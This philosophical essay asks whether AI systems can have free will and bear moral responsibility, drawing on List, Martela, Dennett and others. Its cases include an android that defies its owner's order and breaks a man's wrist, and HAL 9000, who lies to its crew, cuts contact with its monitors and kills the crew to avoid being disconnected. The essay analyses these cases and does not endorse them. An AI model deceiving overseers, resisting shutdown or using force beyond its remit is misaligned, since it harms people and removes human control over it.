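# Can a machine with free will be responsible for acts its owners did not intend?

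## What the question asks and the ideas it depends on

Being morally responsible for an act means being a fitting target of blame or praise for it. Philosophers have mostly asked what this requires of human beings. The question also arises for machines when one does something that neither its builders nor its owner intended. Playwrights and novelists imagined such machines decades before engineers could build them.

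In an invented case, an android works the night desk of a small hotel. A man bringing insulin to his wife asks for the key to her room, and the hotelier, by telephone, orders the android to hand it over. The android refuses because it has concluded from the man's manner that he means to hurt her. When he reaches across the desk, the android seizes his arm and breaks his wrist.

The android may be to blame, or the company that designed and trained it, or its owner, the hotelier who left it alone on a night desk. It is also possible that neither the android nor any person deserves blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

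### Three ways an act can be unintended

The hotelier did not want anyone's wrist broken. But she could say the same in two quite different versions of the story.

If a pressure sensor in the android's hand had failed and the grip had closed too hard as it passed the key across, that would have been a malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a real malfunction, in which the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. The investigators found it hard to blame any single person, so the problem was how to divide responsibility among people.

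Or suppose the hotelier had told the android to keep the lobby quiet after midnight, and it worked out that the quickest way to silence a shouting guest was to grab him. No part has failed, and the injury comes from pursuing a goal that the owner set. The owner may be at fault for giving such a loose order, and the maker for not preventing the android from using force. But unlike a machine with a jammed sensor, the android chose the means that caused the injury.

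In the original story, the android understands the order, weighs it against the wife's safety, and acts to protect her. This considered refusal gives the best reason to think that the machine itself might deserve blame (or praise, had the husband been dangerous). But the boundary between refusal and harmful means is not sharp. If the maker trained the android to protect guests above everything else, what the hotelier sees as a refusal is, for the maker, a bad way of pursuing the goal the maker gave it.

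### Departing from its programming

People often describe a rebellious machine as having overcome its programming. This can mean that the machine broke an instruction, as the android did when it kept the key. It can mean that the machine defeated its designer's purpose, which in the android's case was to provide the company with a safe night porter. Or it can mean that the machine produced a different output from the one its program specified, where the program of a trained system includes the numbers set by training.

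A working machine can break instructions and defeat its designer's purpose, but it cannot run contrary to its code, because its code and input determine what it does. The Therac-25, for example, harmed the patients it was meant to treat because it ran a program that contained errors. The mathematician Turing (1950) distinguished an "error of functioning", which comes from a mechanical or electrical fault, from an "error of conclusion", a false result that can come from a machine in perfect order, such as one that sometimes generalises badly from experience. The android's belief about the husband was an error of conclusion.

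A machine that learns changes its own rules, but Turing argued that these are lesser, temporary rules, and that fixed rules underneath govern how they change. He compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. A machine can also surprise people while still following its code. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next.

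The ambiguity matters because neither reading gives a workable test of free will. If free will required running contrary to the code, only a broken machine could qualify, and a short circuit is not a free choice. Humans would fail the test too, since no one acts against the laws that govern their own nerve cells. If breaking an instruction were enough, a printer that ignores the "print" command would have free will. So neither "it only did what its code determined" nor "it disobeyed" settles whether the android is responsible. The first claim does not clear the maker either, because the fact that the code produced an act does not show whether anyone intended it or took enough care to prevent it.

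### Responsibility, causation and liability

The android caused the fracture, but that alone does not make it responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person may be blameless despite causing the explosion. Young children often cause harm, but they are not the kind of agent that can bear moral responsibility at all.

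Liability is a legal duty to pay or undergo punishment for a harm, and it can exist without moral fault. An employer who did nothing wrong may still have to compensate the victim of an employee's carelessness. A court might likewise make the hotelier pay for the wrist injury, but that would not settle whether she did anything wrong.

Machines would qualify as responsible fairly easily on an older view. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is only to ask whose future conduct punishment or reward will improve. Turing built a simple "child machine" in which a punishment signal made the preceding behaviour less likely to recur, and he remarked that this did not require the machine to have feelings. Such a device could qualify as a responsible agent by Schlick's standard. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace objected to a later version of this view on the grounds that blame is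 a response to past wrongdoing, whereas the view covers anyone our response might usefully influence, even if they do not deserve blame.

Most philosophers name two conditions for an agent to be a fitting target of blame. The control condition requires that the agent had the right kind of control over the act. The knowledge condition requires that it knew, or should have known, what it was doing and that it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with the case of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John would seem to need to be aware of four things: what he is doing (he may think the button is a light switch), its moral significance, its likely consequences and some alternative open to him. Philosophers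 dispute the details of each.

Philosophers disagree about what John must understand about the moral significance of his act. Some think he must believe the act is wrong. Others think he only needs to understand the feature that makes it wrong, which is that Mary will get hurt. A machine might reliably represent that an act will injure someone without having a concept of wrongness, and the two camps would disagree about whether it meets the condition.

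Ignorance can be an excuse, meaning a fact that removes or lessens blame for a wrongful act, but most philosophers think it fails as an excuse when the agent is at fault for being ignorant. If John threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread, saying "I thought it was the light" does little to excuse him. The same is true of a hotelier who never read the android's manual, and it may be true of the android, since it could have called upstairs to ask.

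### Free will and the machine

The control condition raises the oldest dispute among philosophers in this area, which is whether free will could exist if determinism were true. Free will is the capacity to choose between courses of action and to control what one then does. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human choices.

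Compatibilists say that it could. Schlick, like Hobbes and Hume before him, held that the opposite of freedom is compulsion, such as chains, a locked door or a gun to the head. A choice can have causes without anyone having forced it. Many compatibilists added that a person could have done otherwise if they would have done otherwise had they so chosen. This analysis has a known flaw, since it counts someone in the grip of an overwhelming compulsion as free to refrain, even though that person cannot choose to refrain. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility does not require alternatives. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to do something, and Black, who wants it done, stands ready to interfere with Jones's thinking if he wavers. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that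 Black can be sure what Jones will do only if determinism already holds in the story, which is the point in dispute. For a compatibilist, the fact that the android's code determined its refusal does not settle whether it acted freely. That depends on whether the android acted on aims of its own or under something like compulsion. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists. One difficulty for the view is that brainwashed people also act as they choose, and a company chose what this android would care about.

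Libertarians, in the non-political sense, hold that free will exists and requires an open future. The best-known argument that determinism would rule it out is Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the remote past and the laws of nature. Neither of those is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. On this view, an android that runs a deterministic program does not have free will. It is doubtful that adding chance would give it any. If a random number tipped the android into grabbing the arm, the future was open, but the act was no more up to the android than the fall of a coin. Turing recommended a random element in learning machines, but for the practical reason that guessing can be a better way to search than working through every possibility in order. Libertarians face the same difficulty about chance in human beings, and until they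 solve it they cannot easily say what a machine with a source of chance would lack.

Free-will sceptics think that nobody has free will and that what we take for a free choice is no more under our control than a reflex. If they are right, the android does not deserve blame, but neither do the hotelier, the engineers or anyone else, so scepticism does not distinguish machines from people. Derk Pereboom, who rejects the idea that wrongdoers deserve blame, would still keep some of our blaming practices to protect potential victims, repair relationships and improve character. A sceptic could therefore take the android off the night desk and tell its maker to retrain it without thinking that either deserved blame.

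List's test for free will has three conditions: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. List treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, so a machine could have free will and still not be responsible for its acts. A responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought, which animals arguably are not.

### Whether a program has beliefs and aims

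Saying that the android has aims, or that it reached a conclusion about the husband, assumes that it has states that work as beliefs and desires. Philosophers use the term "intentional agency" for acting towards goals on the basis of such states. Without intentional agency, the android's movement was not a refusal.

Daniel Dennett offered a way of deciding whether a system has beliefs and desires. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up (the physical stance), from its design (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent and asking what it would do given its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). His standing example was a chess-playing computer. The physical stance is most useful when something goes wrong. *Intentional systems* (Coyne, 2023) gives the example of a struck match that fails to light because it is wet. The physical stance also suits the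 broken pressure sensor, but to explain the refusal we say that the android thought the man was dangerous and wanted to protect the woman. For Dennett, if such explanations predict a system's behaviour well and across a wide range, the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to establish. Readers who think this makes minds too much a matter of interpretation can accept List's weaker version, in which success from the intentional stance is evidence of real agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive.

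John Searle thinks a program could pass any such test and have no beliefs at all. In the Chinese room thought experiment, from *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that, unknown to him, are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, or any state that is about something in the world.

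Searle anticipated the objection that an android, unlike a room, has eyes and hands. He argues that if the man were inside the robot, with some of the incoming symbols coming from its camera and some of the outgoing ones moving its limbs, he would still know only which shape follows which. Another reply is that the man is only one component and the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. Nothing in the system would then lie outside him, and he would still understand nothing. This answer assumes that nothing inside the man could understand what the man does not, and someone who already attributes understanding to the organised process as a whole has little reason to grant that. Searle's stronger objection is that some of his opponents would attribute beliefs to a thermostat. List answers this by attributing choice to a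 system only where doing so explains its behaviour better than a description of the mechanism would, which it does not for a thermostat.

If Searle is right, the night porter never refused anything, and only the human beings in the story have aims, so either they share the blame or nobody is to blame. But Searle denies only that running a program is enough for thought. He holds that brains are machines and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

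### Where the theme comes from

The first robots to carry that name were made of a synthetic living substance, rather than being computers running programs. They appear in *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek (1920), set in the island headquarters of a corporation that mass-produces tireless artificial workers in human form. The play opened in Prague in 1921, reached New York the next year and brought the word "robot" into English. A visitor, Helena Glory, wants to improve the robots' lives and persuades one of the company's scientists to secretly make some of them more like people. The robots revolt and kill almost everyone. Blame could fall on the robots, Helena, the scientist or the directors who went on selling robots. Čapek cared most about the humans, complaining to critics that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots" (quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R.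 (Rossum's Universal Robots)*).

Isaac Asimov tired of robots that turn on their makers, so he built the Three Laws of Robotics into his own and first spelled them out in the story *Runaround* (1942). A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless that would break the First Law. It must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Under these rules a robot that withholds a key from a man it thinks dangerous is working as designed, but one that breaks his wrist is not. In *Runaround* two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, without which the heat will kill them. They give the order casually, the makers have strengthened this model's drive to protect itself, and there is danger near the selenium pool. The robot circles the pool at the distance where its drives to obey and to protect itself balance. No part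 of it has failed, and it has broken none of the Laws. One of the men ends the deadlock by walking out into the heat, so that the First Law overrides the other two.

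## Voyager and the Spitenik drone: whether a programmed system can have free will

Asimov's robot circles the selenium pool because two drives balance at a certain distance, and it would be odd to say that it chose to do so. The hotel android, which weighed an order against a woman's safety, seems more like it made a choice, yet both run on code. The philosopher Christian List's test for free will is meant to tell such cases apart. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist at Aalto University in Finland, has applied it to two machines, one real and one imagined, and concluded that both pass.

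### The three conditions

List applies the same three conditions to machines as to people and animals.

When List judges whether a system is an intentional agent, he counts any state that represents how things are as a belief, and any state that represents a goal or ranks possible outcomes as a desire. He responds to the objection that a language model has neither because its training only rewarded it for predicting text. He argues, following the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, that an accurate internal map of the world helps with predicting text, so training may produce one as a by-product. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who in 2023 found individual units inside language models that reliably encoded places and dates. This is some evidence that language models have beliefs, but not that they have desires.

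List argues that any explanation of behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires presupposes alternative possibilities. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them and picked one. An engineer who asks why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping makes a similar assumption about the car.

Frankfurt thought an agent could be responsible without having had alternatives, and Dennett sometimes agreed. Dennett's example was Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church asked him to recant. We regard Luther's stand as free, so freedom seems not to require an alternative. List argues instead that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. The android might likewise have been able to hand over the key, even if its concern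 for guests made this very unlikely.

Causal control means that the agent's intention is the "difference-making cause" of the act. For that, two statements must be true:

1. If the agent did not have the intention, it would not perform the act.
2. If the agent had the intention in other, similar circumstances, it would also perform the act.

Someone who raises an arm to vote "yes" normally satisfies both conditions. The arm would have stayed down without the intention to vote "yes", and with that intention it would still have gone up if the room had been slightly warmer. The android also satisfies both conditions if it grabbed the man because it intended to stop him. But in the version of the story where a pressure sensor failed, the injury depended on the sensor. The android intended only to pass the key across, and acting on the same intention would have hurt nobody if the sensor had worked.

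### How a deterministic program can leave options open

If the android's code and input determine what it does, it is hard to see how it could have had any alternatives. Compatibilists who don't think free will requires alternatives can ignore this problem, but List's definition includes them. He answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system.

A toy example is an android whose entire memory holds one number from 1 to 9. The numbers 1 to 5 are five ways of being in the same state of mind, in which the android thinks the man may be dangerous, wants to protect his wife, wants to obey the hotelier, and has not decided whether to hand over the key. With 6 or 7 it intends to keep the key, and with 8 or 9 to hand it over. The program replaces each of the first five numbers with a fixed successor.

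| Number in memory | State of mind | Next number | Intention | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undecided | 6 | To refuse | Keeps the key |
| 2 | Undecided | 7 | To refuse | Keeps the key |
| 3 | Undecided | 7 | To refuse | Keeps the key |
| 4 | Undecided | 8 | To comply | Hands it over |
| 5 | Undecided | 9 | To comply | Hands it over |

Nothing in this program is random. An engineer who reads the number 4 in memory knows that the android will hand over the key. But someone who knows only what the android believes and wants has to allow that it might keep the key. If the five numbers turn up equally often, the best prediction from its beliefs and desires is a three-in-five chance that it keeps the key. So an accurate theory of the android as an agent involves chances, even though the code does not. List thinks that free will depends on the options the android has when described as an agent,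 because a description of the code doesn't include agents or choices.

The toy example also illustrates causal control. Suppose that the number 6 came up and the android kept the key. The difference-making cause was the android's intention to refuse, not the number 6. With a 7 in memory, it would have had the same intention and still kept the key, whereas with an 8 or a 9 it would have lacked that intention and handed the key over. List says the same of brains, where we can't tell what a person's act depended on from the exact state of the nerve cells, because that state is too detailed.

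Even a tossed coin is open in this sense, though, because the description "someone tossed it" leaves both heads and tails possible while the exact spin settles the result. List does not credit the coin with free will because it has no beliefs or desires, so on his account the requirement of intentional agency, more than openness, determines which systems have free will.

A defender of van Inwagen's Consequence Argument will also be unpersuaded. With 4 in memory, the android was going to hand over the key, and the 4 came from earlier states and a program that were not up to the android. List does not show otherwise. He argues that questions about what an agent could have done concern options at the level of agency, but someone who cares about the number in memory can reply that this changes the subject.

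Another difficulty is what separates state 3 from state 4. If the android is slightly more worried in state 3, a fuller description of its mind would mention that, and the second option would disappear. If the difference has no psychological meaning, like a rounding error, then it seems to be luck that the android decided to refuse. List's two statements connect the android's intention to its act, but not its beliefs and desires to its intention, so he is left with a version of the libertarians' problem about chance.

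### Predictable agents and simple machines

Being able to predict a machine's behaviour does not show that it lacks free will. List, who dislikes alcohol, points out that his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink in a restaurant because they know his reasons, yet he still chooses the drink. Being unpredictable is not enough for free will either. Nobody could guess the next number from Turing's small program on the Manchester computer, but the program made no choices.

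Simple machines are a harder problem for the test. List denies that a thermostat has free will because saying it chooses explains no more than calling it a switch that responds to temperature. A chess computer compares the legal moves and picks the one that scores best on some formula, which looks more like choosing. List denies that it has free will too, because he thinks a rule that takes each board position to exactly one next position explains its behaviour equally well without mentioning choice.

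This works for the thermostat, but the chess computer is a less clear case. There are far too many positions to write out the rule one position at a time, so stating it would probably require the formula for scoring moves, which encodes the computer's goals. List concedes in a footnote that someone who relies on the formula may not have eliminated choice. He also allows that agency can be rich or narrow and that free will may come in degrees, so he could attribute a very small amount of free will to a strong chess program. That seems more natural than drawing a sharp line between the chess program and the android.

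It is also a little strange that a machine should count as having free will because nobody can explain it more simply, since the android might then lose its free will if engineers learned to trace every step of its processing. But the toy android's engineer can read the number in memory and predict the act perfectly, and still has to mention the intention to say what the act depended on. This suggests that a complete account of the mechanism would not make the account in terms of intentions redundant.

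### What Voyager and Spitenik do

Voyager plays Minecraft, a video game in which players dig materials out of a landscape of blocks and make tools and buildings from them. Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built it in 2023 around OpenAI's language model GPT-4. During play, one part of the system, rather than a person, chooses the next task, such as making a stone pickaxe, based on what Voyager is carrying, what is nearby and how hungry its character is. Another part writes a short program to do the task and runs it in the game. If the attempt fails, the system uses the error messages and the state of the game to rewrite the program. It stores the programs that work and reuses them in harder tasks.

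Spitenik is a fictional assassin drone imagined by Martela. Because it is meant to kill people, it is a more useful case for questions of blame than Voyager, an agent that mines iron in Minecraft.

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that the only workable way to explain what Voyager or the Spitenik drone does is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. If Voyager walks away from a forest and starts digging into a hillside, the explanation is that it wants iron and has registered that there is some in the hill. That explanation gives it a goal and something like a belief. Voyager also had alternatives, since it could have gone fishing or cut more wood, and the system chose iron in view of what it already had. List's two statements about causal control are, in this case, that Voyager would have gone to the water if it had chosen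 fishing, and that it would have dug in a different hill if the iron had been there.

The same reasoning applies to the drone. Suppose its commanders send Spitenik to kill an officer, and the officer is not at the house where they expected him. The drone might wait, search the next village or return to base. To predict which, an observer needs to know what it believes about the officer's movements and how it ranks the options. It would have followed him without firing if its aim had been to photograph him, and it would have taken a different road if he had. All this would be very hard to predict from only a record of the signals in its circuits.

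Martela says these agents have "functional free will", meaning that we cannot understand or predict their behaviour without assuming they have free will. He does not claim that they are conscious or that they have "physical free will", in which an intention would change the course of physical causes. List agrees with most of this but dislikes the distinction between functional and physical free will, because "functional" suggests a lesser kind. He thinks there is only one kind of free will, and that it exists at the level of agents.

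The weak step is the claim that no other explanation would work. Voyager's current task is a line of readable text, so causal control is unusually easy to check: an experimenter could replace "mine iron" with "catch a fish" and see what happens. But this also allows an explanation that makes Voyager sound much less like a mind, which is that one component passed an instruction to another. That explanation doesn't cover why GPT-4 proposed iron in the first place, and nobody can read the answer off the numbers that training produced. Martela would say that the system wanted iron, while a follower of Searle would say that GPT-4 wanted nothing and produced the words that a good player might have written. Voyager's success at the game is consistent with both views.

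List attributes free will to the whole system that makes choices, just as we attribute it to a person and not to the person's brain. If Voyager has free will, it would therefore belong to the combination of GPT-4, the stored programs, and the parts that propose and check tasks, not to GPT-4 alone or to the computer. OpenAI made GPT-4 and other people built the agent around it, so Voyager has more than one maker.

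Most AI systems also do nothing until someone gives them a task. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that they therefore do not act independently, and that we should see their acts as collaborations that humans start and supervise. List replies that an agent can be dormant between tasks, like a hibernating animal, and still make choices while it is active. He adds that some systems, such as a military drone guarding a coastline, could run for long periods and deal with situations that nobody described in advance. Spitenik on a long hunt would be similar. But Nyholm's argument still applies to responsibility, because someone did send the drone.

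### Lovelace's objection

The idea that a machine's acts belong to the people who instruct it is much older than language models. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. If that is true of all machines, then Voyager's builders indirectly made its decision to mine iron.

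Turing gave several replies to Lovelace in his 1950 paper. He argued that she was describing the machine she knew, and that her evidence gave her no reason to think every possible machine would be the same. He also doubted that people originate much in her sense, since a person's original work may grow out of what they were taught or follow from well-known general principles.

One version of Lovelace's objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines often surprised him, largely because he was careless in calculating what they would do. He expected critics to answer that the machine deserved no credit, because the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book requires the same creative act, and we do not conclude that people and books contain nothing new. He thought the objection rested on the assumption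 that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians.

His best answer is that the teacher of a learning machine often has little idea of what is going on inside it, so it is strange to insist that the machine does only what the teacher knows how to order. Voyager's builders, for example, did not know how to write most of the programs it would store, or which tasks it would attempt at a given time.

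Turing, however, was defending the possibility of machines that think, and a machine's goals do not become its own just because it goes beyond what its builders knew. Voyager's builders gave it a standing instruction to discover and accomplish as many different things as possible and become the best Minecraft player in the world. It settled on iron by itself, but only in pursuit of the goal they had given it.

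### Whether an agent must be the source of its goals

The libertarian philosopher Robert Kane holds that an agent acts with free will only if it is, to some extent, the ultimate source of its own purposes. If a person's character fully explains an act, the person must be partly responsible for having that character. To avoid an endless regress, Kane says that we sometimes make choices that earlier events do not determine and that shape who we become. He calls these self-forming actions. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being assaulted and is torn between stopping to help and going on. She tries to do both, and although nothing determines in advance which effort will succeed, she will have acted for her own reasons either way.

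The undecided android is in a rather similar position, since it wants both to obey and to protect. But its program determines which desire wins, and a company gave it both desires. With a source of real randomness, the program would no longer determine the winner, but both desires would still come from the company.

List thinks this asks for too much. Nobody controls everything that formed their personality, and if free will required that, no human being would have it. A judge who asks whether a defendant acted freely wants to know whether she was sleepwalking or acting under a compulsion, not whether she created her own character. Kane could fairly say that he asks only for some control over one's character. Still, List is right that people get by in court and in ordinary conversation without settling how much control anyone has over their character.

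*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, objects that List has described "functional autonomy" and merely called it free will. Functional autonomy is the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly without a human directing each step. The paper argues that although List's description is useful for explaining behaviour, this does not make the behaviour free. It distinguishes functional autonomy from strong free will, which also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. Moral responsibility, it argues, requires all of this as well as sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons. The paper places all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy.

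The point about usefulness has some force, because a good explanation can mention an aim without showing that the agent was free. We can explain an addict's theft by the desire for a drug, for example. List would answer that compulsion interferes with choice or control. But the addict's act depends on an intention exactly as List's two statements describe. To deny that the addict acted freely, List has to say that no alternatives were open, and it is not obvious that the best explanation of a carefully planned theft would include that claim.

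Perhaps the addict lacks the ability to revise their goals. Suppose two versions of Spitenik both find the officer in a schoolyard full of children. One can only work out how to reach the target, while the other can conclude that the killing is not worth doing and abandon it. We would more readily call the second one free. But it could abandon the mission without revising an *ultimate* goal, if it already cared more about children than about its orders. To revise its most basic goals in light of its values, it would need even more basic values, and one could then ask whether it can revise those. People face the same limit, and a mother who could not stop caring about her child, however hard she reflected, would be no less free for it. So it seems reasonable to require that a free agent be able to give up some goals for the sake of others, but not that it be able to revise all of them.

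Other parts of the Sharif critique are less convincing. It accuses List of treating descriptions of beliefs and goals as convenient summaries with no causal role, but his condition of causal control requires intentions to make a difference to what the system does. The critique also cites experiments by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which people were more willing to attribute free will to agents they believed were conscious and could feel emotions such as guilt. Those results show how people apply the concept, but people may be wrong about what free will requires. The two philosophers also argue that nothing can care about its values without feeling anything. List treats consciousness as a separate matter, because he thinks a system with no experiences could in principle still choose and control its acts.

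### From free will to responsibility

A machine that passed List's test would not automatically deserve blame, since it might be incapable of moral thought. List defines free will as a capacity that helps to explain what an agent does, whereas holding an agent responsible is a moral judgement. Dennett tied the two more closely and thought the free will worth wanting was the kind that supports moral responsibility. The disagreement is partly about words, because a reader who follows Dennett can accept that List has shown machines may meet one requirement for free will, but not that they can meet the further requirement of moral thought.

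According to The Debrief, Martela agrees with List that free will is not enough for responsibility. He concludes that developers should give AI systems a moral compass, and he warns in a statement from Aalto University that developers who instruct a system how to behave also pass on their own moral convictions. Spitenik would need moral convictions, though Voyager does not while it is alone in its game. Martela's account of Spitenik's goals and alternatives leaves open whether the drone understands anything about killing beyond how to do it.

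The Sharif critique warns that talk of free machines will let companies escape blame by claiming that the system made the decision. The worry is reasonable, but the excuse would be a bad one even if the machine did have free will. Companies also weigh options and act on their goals, and List argues that they can qualify as free agents by the same test, so the company may be a second free agent that the excuse leaves out. The machine's free will would not clear the company, just as a hired killer's free will does not clear the person who hired him.

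## HAL 9000: intention, the guilty mind and excuses

Nobody wanted HAL 9000 to kill anyone, unlike Spitenik, whose commanders in Martela's example want it to kill someone. HAL is the computer that runs the spaceship Discovery in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film by Stanley Kubrick and novel by Arthur C. Clarke. It kills four of the five men on board. HAL makes plans and talks about its own doubts, which suggests it could have a guilty mind, but it also has several plausible excuses.

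### What HAL does and why

Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake during the voyage, and three others are in hibernation. HAL reports that part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts find nothing wrong with the part and discuss disconnecting HAL. In the film they shut themselves in a small pod so that HAL can't hear them, but it reads their lips. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, cuts off life support to the sleeping men and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman enters through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory blocks until it stops talking. In the novel the three sleepers die differently. Bowman threatens to disconnect HAL if it interferes with his waking them. HAL gives in, but as he starts to wake them, it opens the airlock doors and lets the air out of the ship.

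In chapter 27 of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Clarke explains why HAL acts as it does. HAL knows that Discovery is going to look for alien life, but the mission planners have ordered it to hide this from Bowman and Poole. Concealing the truth gives HAL a feeling that Clarke compares to guilt. It starts to make mistakes and, without admitting to itself what it is doing, tries to cut the radio link with Earth, where people are monitoring its performance. Clarke writes that HAL might have coped with all this if no one had threatened to disconnect it.

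The film doesn't settle why HAL breaks down. A recorded message near the end reveals that HAL knew the secret, but nobody says that this caused the breakdown. Shmoop's study guide *2001* raises the possibility that HAL invented the antenna fault to get an astronaut outside. Kubrick told Joseph Gelmis, in an interview for *The Film Director as Superstar*, that HAL had an emotional crisis because it "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?* points out that early drafts of the script and the sequel suggest that the secrecy order caused the breakdown. The planners bear much more responsibility in Clarke's version than in Kubrick's.

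### The guilty mind

Daniel Dennett, who proposed the intentional stance, examined HAL's guilt in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), which the MIT Press republished online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). He begins with mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"), the culpable state of mind that Anglo-American law requires for a crime such as murder. It can consist of a purpose, a belief or negligence, none of which requires emotion. A cold-blooded murderer gets no leniency for feeling nothing, and Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could also be guilty of murder. Dennett thought that many computer programs already had simple purposes and beliefs.

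The law, however, has traditionally held that an AI agent cannot be responsible for a crime because it lacks legal personhood, intent, capacity or knowledge, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) reports. The law can grant or refuse personhood, but whether a machine has intent or knowledge depends on facts about the machine. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that much of the theory of intention applies to anything that plans towards goals with limited resources, whether or not it has consciousness or free will. Courts cannot look inside human minds, so they infer intent from behaviour that is clearly aimed at something, as *Operational Agency* (2026) notes. It proposes using an AI system's pursuit of goals in the same way.

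HAL had intent by that standard. In the film it tells Bowman that it knows the astronauts planned to disconnect it and that it cannot allow this. But its state of mind may have differed from one act to the next. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites an account of deception that requires a false statement, knowledge that it is false and an intention that the other person believe it. The report about the antenna was false, but the HAL of the novel may not have known that, because it was hiding its motive from itself. HAL meets all three conditions later, when it has just emptied the ship of air and tells Bowman that something seems to have happened to the life-support system.

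The killings also differ in how clearly HAL intended them. Bowman likes to think that HAL did not mean to kill Poole, and was only trying to destroy the evidence of its false report before it panicked. If he is right, Poole's death was not murder in the ordinary sense, because HAL did not intend it. HAL clearly meant to kill the three sleeping men, because Clarke describes it deciding to remove "the source of his frustrations" and carry on alone.

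### Deep Blue and thinking about one's own thoughts

Dennett uses chess to answer the objection that HAL's programmers did the killing through HAL. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match that Kasparov went on to win. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn. According to Dennett, neither Murray Campbell, one of its designers, nor the grandmasters watching would have dared to consider taking the pawn under such pressure. The designers did not find the winning moves, so it was Deep Blue that beat Kasparov, not them. We can congratulate them, much as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers for his victory in the match.

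This is a better reply to Lovelace than most, because it concerns a real machine that outplayed its builders. However, we also credit a racehorse with winning a race without thinking it morally responsible for anything. Dennett agrees that Deep Blue falls short of moral responsibility. It could not cheat or do wrong in any other way. A human grandmaster might lose a game on purpose to save someone's life, and we might blame one who refused to. To face a choice like that, Deep Blue would have to perceive the world outside the board and manage many projects at once. Dennett thinks it would then need to watch its own thinking for bad habits and dead ends.

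He calls this ability higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires, and considers it necessary for moral responsibility. Deep Blue avoided searching the same line of play twice, but only because of a fixed rule that it could not examine or change.

Dennett says little about why responsibility requires this, but the hotel android suggests a reason. An android that can only believe the man is dangerous will act on that belief, while one that can also suspect it tends to misjudge nervous people can stop and call upstairs. It would be unfair to blame an android that lacks this ability for failing to correct itself. A person who never reflects but could have doesn't have the same excuse, so responsibility depends on having the ability rather than using it.

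HAL seems able to reflect on its own mental states. It recognises that the fault in the antenna is new to it, remarking that it has never seen anything quite like it. It complains that it can't rid itself of a suspicion about the mission. When it tells Bowman of its enthusiasm for the mission, the claim could be sincere or a desperate trick, and Dennett thinks only a mind with this kind of complexity could be capable of both. A present-day language model could produce all these sentences, so they would be weak evidence on their own. Clarke removes the doubt by describing HAL's thoughts from the inside. With a real machine, someone would have to check whether its reports about its thinking matched how it reached its decisions.

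Dennett also requires a moral agent to have some understanding of human life, though not much, since we blame men who can't see women as people. Clarke's HAL feels something like guilt about hiding the truth and apparently none about killing. The lack of guilt about killing reflects badly on HAL's character, but it doesn't show that HAL failed to understand what it was doing.

### Insanity and brainwashing

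Insanity is the first excuse Dennett considers. HAL may have had states that worked like emotions, shifting its attention and affecting what it treated as urgent, and these could break down as human emotions do. Dennett leaves open whether they would be real emotions, but Kubrick called HAL "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure" in "The Other Hal Screenplay", a February 1966 document quoted by Abrams, a scholar who has studied the character. Dennett argues that a confirmed diagnosis of insanity should reduce HAL's responsibility, whether the cause was a blown fuse or the stress of the mission.

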